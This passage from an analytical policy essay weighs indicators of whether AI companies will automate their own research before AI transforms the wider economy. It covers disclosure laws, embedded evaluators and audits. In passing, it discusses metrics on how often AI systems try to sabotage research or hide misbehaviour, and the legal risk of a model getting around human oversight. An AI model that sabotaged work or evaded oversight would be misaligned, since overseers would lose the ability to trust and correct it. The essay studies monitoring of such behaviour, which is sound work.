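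Kokotajlo also points out that by 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that world population growth was already speeding up by then, and that figures for single countries would be more reliable. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output, but thought most of his argument still held.

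The best reply is Christiano's, which Kokotajlo reported in a later review of his own essay. AI products take far less time to develop than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy before anyone built a much better one. A commenter on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* similarly found it easy to imagine AI adding trillions of dollars of value well before superintelligence, but expected transformative AI in the 2030s. The reply is convincing if useful systems arrive several years before extremely powerful ones, but much weaker if the gap is a few months or if companies keep the useful systems for their own research.

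If AI use raised economic growth sharply while people still did much of the AI research, that would be good evidence for the economy-first order. Ordinary growth is weak evidence either way, because both orders begin with it. Faster growth can also mislead, because GDP counts data centre construction as investment. Output can therefore grow while companies prepare for AI, before AI has made their customers more productive.

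### Six other indicators

The table shows what each indicator would tend to do in each order.

| Indicator | Research-first order | Economy-first order | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research done by AI | Approaches 100 percent while most office work is unchanged | Stays well below 100 percent while AI takes over office work | AI companies |
| Research spending on inference | Grows faster than inference for customers | Grows more slowly than inference for customers | AI companies |
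| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles in less and less time before output rises | Improves steadily, or speeds up after sales have paid for more compute | AI companies, with outside estimates for released models |
| Time from internal use to release | Gets longer, or hides more progress per month | Stays short because the company needs sales | AI companies, which sometimes publish the dates |
| Capability index | Stays flat between releases, then jumps | Rises in small, frequent steps | Anyone, for released models |
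| Company revenue | Lags behind the company's best systems | Rises early and pays for later research | AI companies, which must publish it if their shares trade publicly |

The share of research done by AI seems the most direct of these, but it can change least when it matters most. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that AI could do almost all research tasks while one human task, such as setting the direction, still limited the pace. If AI then took over that task, progress could speed up dramatically while the share rose only from, say, 98 to 100 percent. (Alan Chan was also a lead author of the September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, with Christoph Winter and others.)

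A company's spending on inference for its own research shows how much AI labour it uses there. Comparing this with its spending on inference for customers helps to separate automation from ordinary company growth. But the ratio can also change because customers buy less, or because a more efficient model does the same research with fewer chips.

Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for inference as a share of research spending, which their model shows would be useful. They reason that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, so if inference is 20 percent of spending, 1 percent more AI labour raises research effort by 0.2 percent. Older estimates imply that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the value of AI labour by roughly 15 to 30 percent. Their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is about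 15 percent more research effort per point, which would require inference to make up between half and all of research spending. At a share of 10 percent, each point would add only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort.

This also provides a check on the 9 percent per point that Cunningham and colleagues derived from Anthropic's staff survey. That figure would require an inference share of 30 to 60 percent, but they think the share is probably still low. Either the staff overestimated their gains, as Cunningham and colleagues believe, or the older estimates understate the value of a better model. One spending figure from each company would help show which is true.

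Algorithmic efficiency measures the pace of research more directly, but outsiders have lacked good figures for training compute since 2024. They can also make estimates only for models they know about, so they would miss most of a hidden research phase. Even accurate figures can mislead, because scoring 50 percent on a test might take less compute every year while the best achievable score stays at 75 percent. Some of the measured gain may also depend on larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

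Toner and colleagues consider the gap between internal and released models one of the easier indicators to collect. But a long gap can have other causes, as with Claude Mythos Preview. The dates are therefore more useful alongside the reason for the delay and a comparison of the two models on the same tests.

Anyone can check a capability index, but it covers only models that outsiders can test. The tests also include few tasks that Toner and colleagues call "messy", which have vague instructions or depend on other people. An index could therefore rise quickly while AI remained poor at most office jobs. A jump in the index may also come from a larger training run rather than from automated research.

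Revenue is a poor measure of both research and economic benefit. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors provide much of the money AI companies spend, so a company could pay for a research phase without any growth in sales. They also cite a study that asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and found that the benefit to users was substantially larger than the companies' revenue. Sales can therefore be slow even when many people use AI, and fast sales of older models don't rule out a much better model in the laboratory.

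The indicators are more useful in combination. If efficiency began improving faster and research inference outgrew customer inference, while revenue and the public index barely moved, the research-first order would be more likely. If revenue and customer inference grew quickly while efficiency improved at its old pace, the economy-first order would be more likely. Outsiders can't make this comparison today because they have regular figures only for revenue and released models.

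### What researchers want companies to publish

Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures they think companies could feasibly share, including the training compute of recent models, total research spending, and the amounts spent on staff, experiments and inference. They also want separate counts of researchers and engineers, and of senior and junior staff, because total headcount is a poor measure of how many people do research.

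One proposed experiment would test whether a shortage of chips would limit automated research. A company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff time and experimental compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would cost less, and a survey of research managers would cost even less. The survey would ask how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

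Suppose the managers expected a 10 percent gain from doubling one input, researchers or compute, a 20 percent gain from doubling the other, and a 90 percent gain from doubling both. Doubling both would then help far more than the separate gains suggest, so researchers and compute would be poor substitutes for each other and chips could soon become a bottleneck. Answers of 40, 45 and 90 percent would suggest that each could largely make up for a shortage of the other. The answers would be less reliable for full automation, though, because no manager has directed a thousand times as many researchers with the same chips.

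Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Some concern the pace and extent of automation, for example how researchers spend their time and how compute is divided between training, experiments and inference. Others concern control, including which actions AI systems may take without human approval, how many defects their work contains, and how often they try to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour.

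One of the easiest metrics to calculate is the share of research spending that goes to compute. If Larch spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on other research costs, the share is 80 percent. If it spends another $5 billion running AI researchers, the share rises to 90 percent. But spending that $5 billion on a larger training run would raise the share by the same amount. Outsiders would therefore also need a breakdown of how the compute was used, which is among the most commercially sensitive figures on the list.

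Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest reporting sensitive figures to governments confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide one company pulling far ahead of the others.

Many of the metrics record automation only after it has happened, so by the time they show a worrying trend, there may be little time left to respond. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves. They might understate automation to avoid government intervention, or publish only impressive figures to attract investors. Outside auditors could check the figures, and standard definitions would make companies easier to compare.

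### Why the same evidence can support both sides

Better data might not settle the disagreement. At the July 2025 workshop described by Toner and colleagues, participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier. Both groups could explain away evidence that seemed to contradict their expectations.

For example, AI models were then poor at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict that performance would catch up once that software improved. Evidence of rapid automation was just as ambiguous. It could mean that each automated task would speed up the automation of the next, or only that AI was taking over the tasks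 that were easiest to describe and check.

Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, and then to having ideas and leading research. They warn that there may be little data on the highest of these levels until shortly before full automation. If new research tasks that AI can't do keep turning up, that would support the view that people will remain central to research.

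These disagreements are easier to test if both sides make dated predictions. Without dates, either side can keep saying that the decisive evidence is still to come. For example, if AI struggles with a mouse and keyboard because of poor software, its performance should improve soon after better software arrives. If AI has automated only the easy tasks, the share of research it does should stop rising while people are still setting the direction.

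### What companies must disclose about internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of any assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, and can do so confidentially. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or very large financial damage, so a company whose research had become ten times as fast would not have to report the speed-up itself.

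New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It builds on California's approach and requires large developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, but this would not require them to report an acceleration that caused no such incident.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose some information about training compute for the models it covers, which could improve estimates of algorithmic efficiency. But its rules for general-purpose models mainly cover those placed on the European market, and Toner and colleagues warn that the Act may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. They also found that neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models revealed much about how far companies had automated research.

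In the September paper, Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that mandatory reporting rules in general either don't adequately cover AI used for internal research or don't say which indicators to report. They want companies to give governments and outside auditors standard figures on the pace of progress and the extent of automation. They also want to know how companies decide to expand internal use of a system. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) describes current public disclosure as minimal and also calls for information on companies' progress towards automation, how they manage the risks and any incidents.

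Mandatory reporting could have drawbacks. Some workshop participants with government experience said companies were already willing to share information informally. Strict duties might lead companies to run everything past their lawyers, and a fixed list of indicators could become outdated. One option is to give governments detailed figures and the public a shorter summary. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which California's law includes, could also reveal information that a company left out of its reports.

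Testing models before release would come too late to reveal a research phase as it began. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the US Commerce Department announced agreements in May 2026 to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so that officials could understand the security implications before the models reached the market. If Larch gave model C to government testers when training finished in month 12, they would first see it nine months after Larch had automated its research.

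### Evaluators and auditors inside the companies

Outside evaluators can see more if they work inside a company before it has a model to release. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

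This access could reveal a research-first path while it is under way, and METR's presence at both companies could make comparisons easier. But the evaluators may not be able to show the public what convinced them. For example, Anthropic removed from the October assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Publication delays also matter more when research is speeding up, because a report delayed by three months may describe systems several generations old. Both arrangements are voluntary, and neither covers other developers.

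In late September 2026, President Trump and six firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits the firms to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

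The administration's AI task force later met the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX), according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Reuters gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum internal-control standards.

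Two commentaries from the auditing industry raise concerns about who will check the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a "giant loophole" in the Accord, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules that would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Desai's company sells such audits, so it could gain from rules that favour established firms. The concern is still reasonable, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

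An audit of safety controls also need not show which path is under way. An auditor can, without measuring how much of the research AI does or how quickly algorithms are improving, confirm that a company restricts what its AI agents may do, records their actions and reports problems to the board. Unless the standards due in January cover these two measures, a company could pass its audit while its research ran at ten times the old pace.
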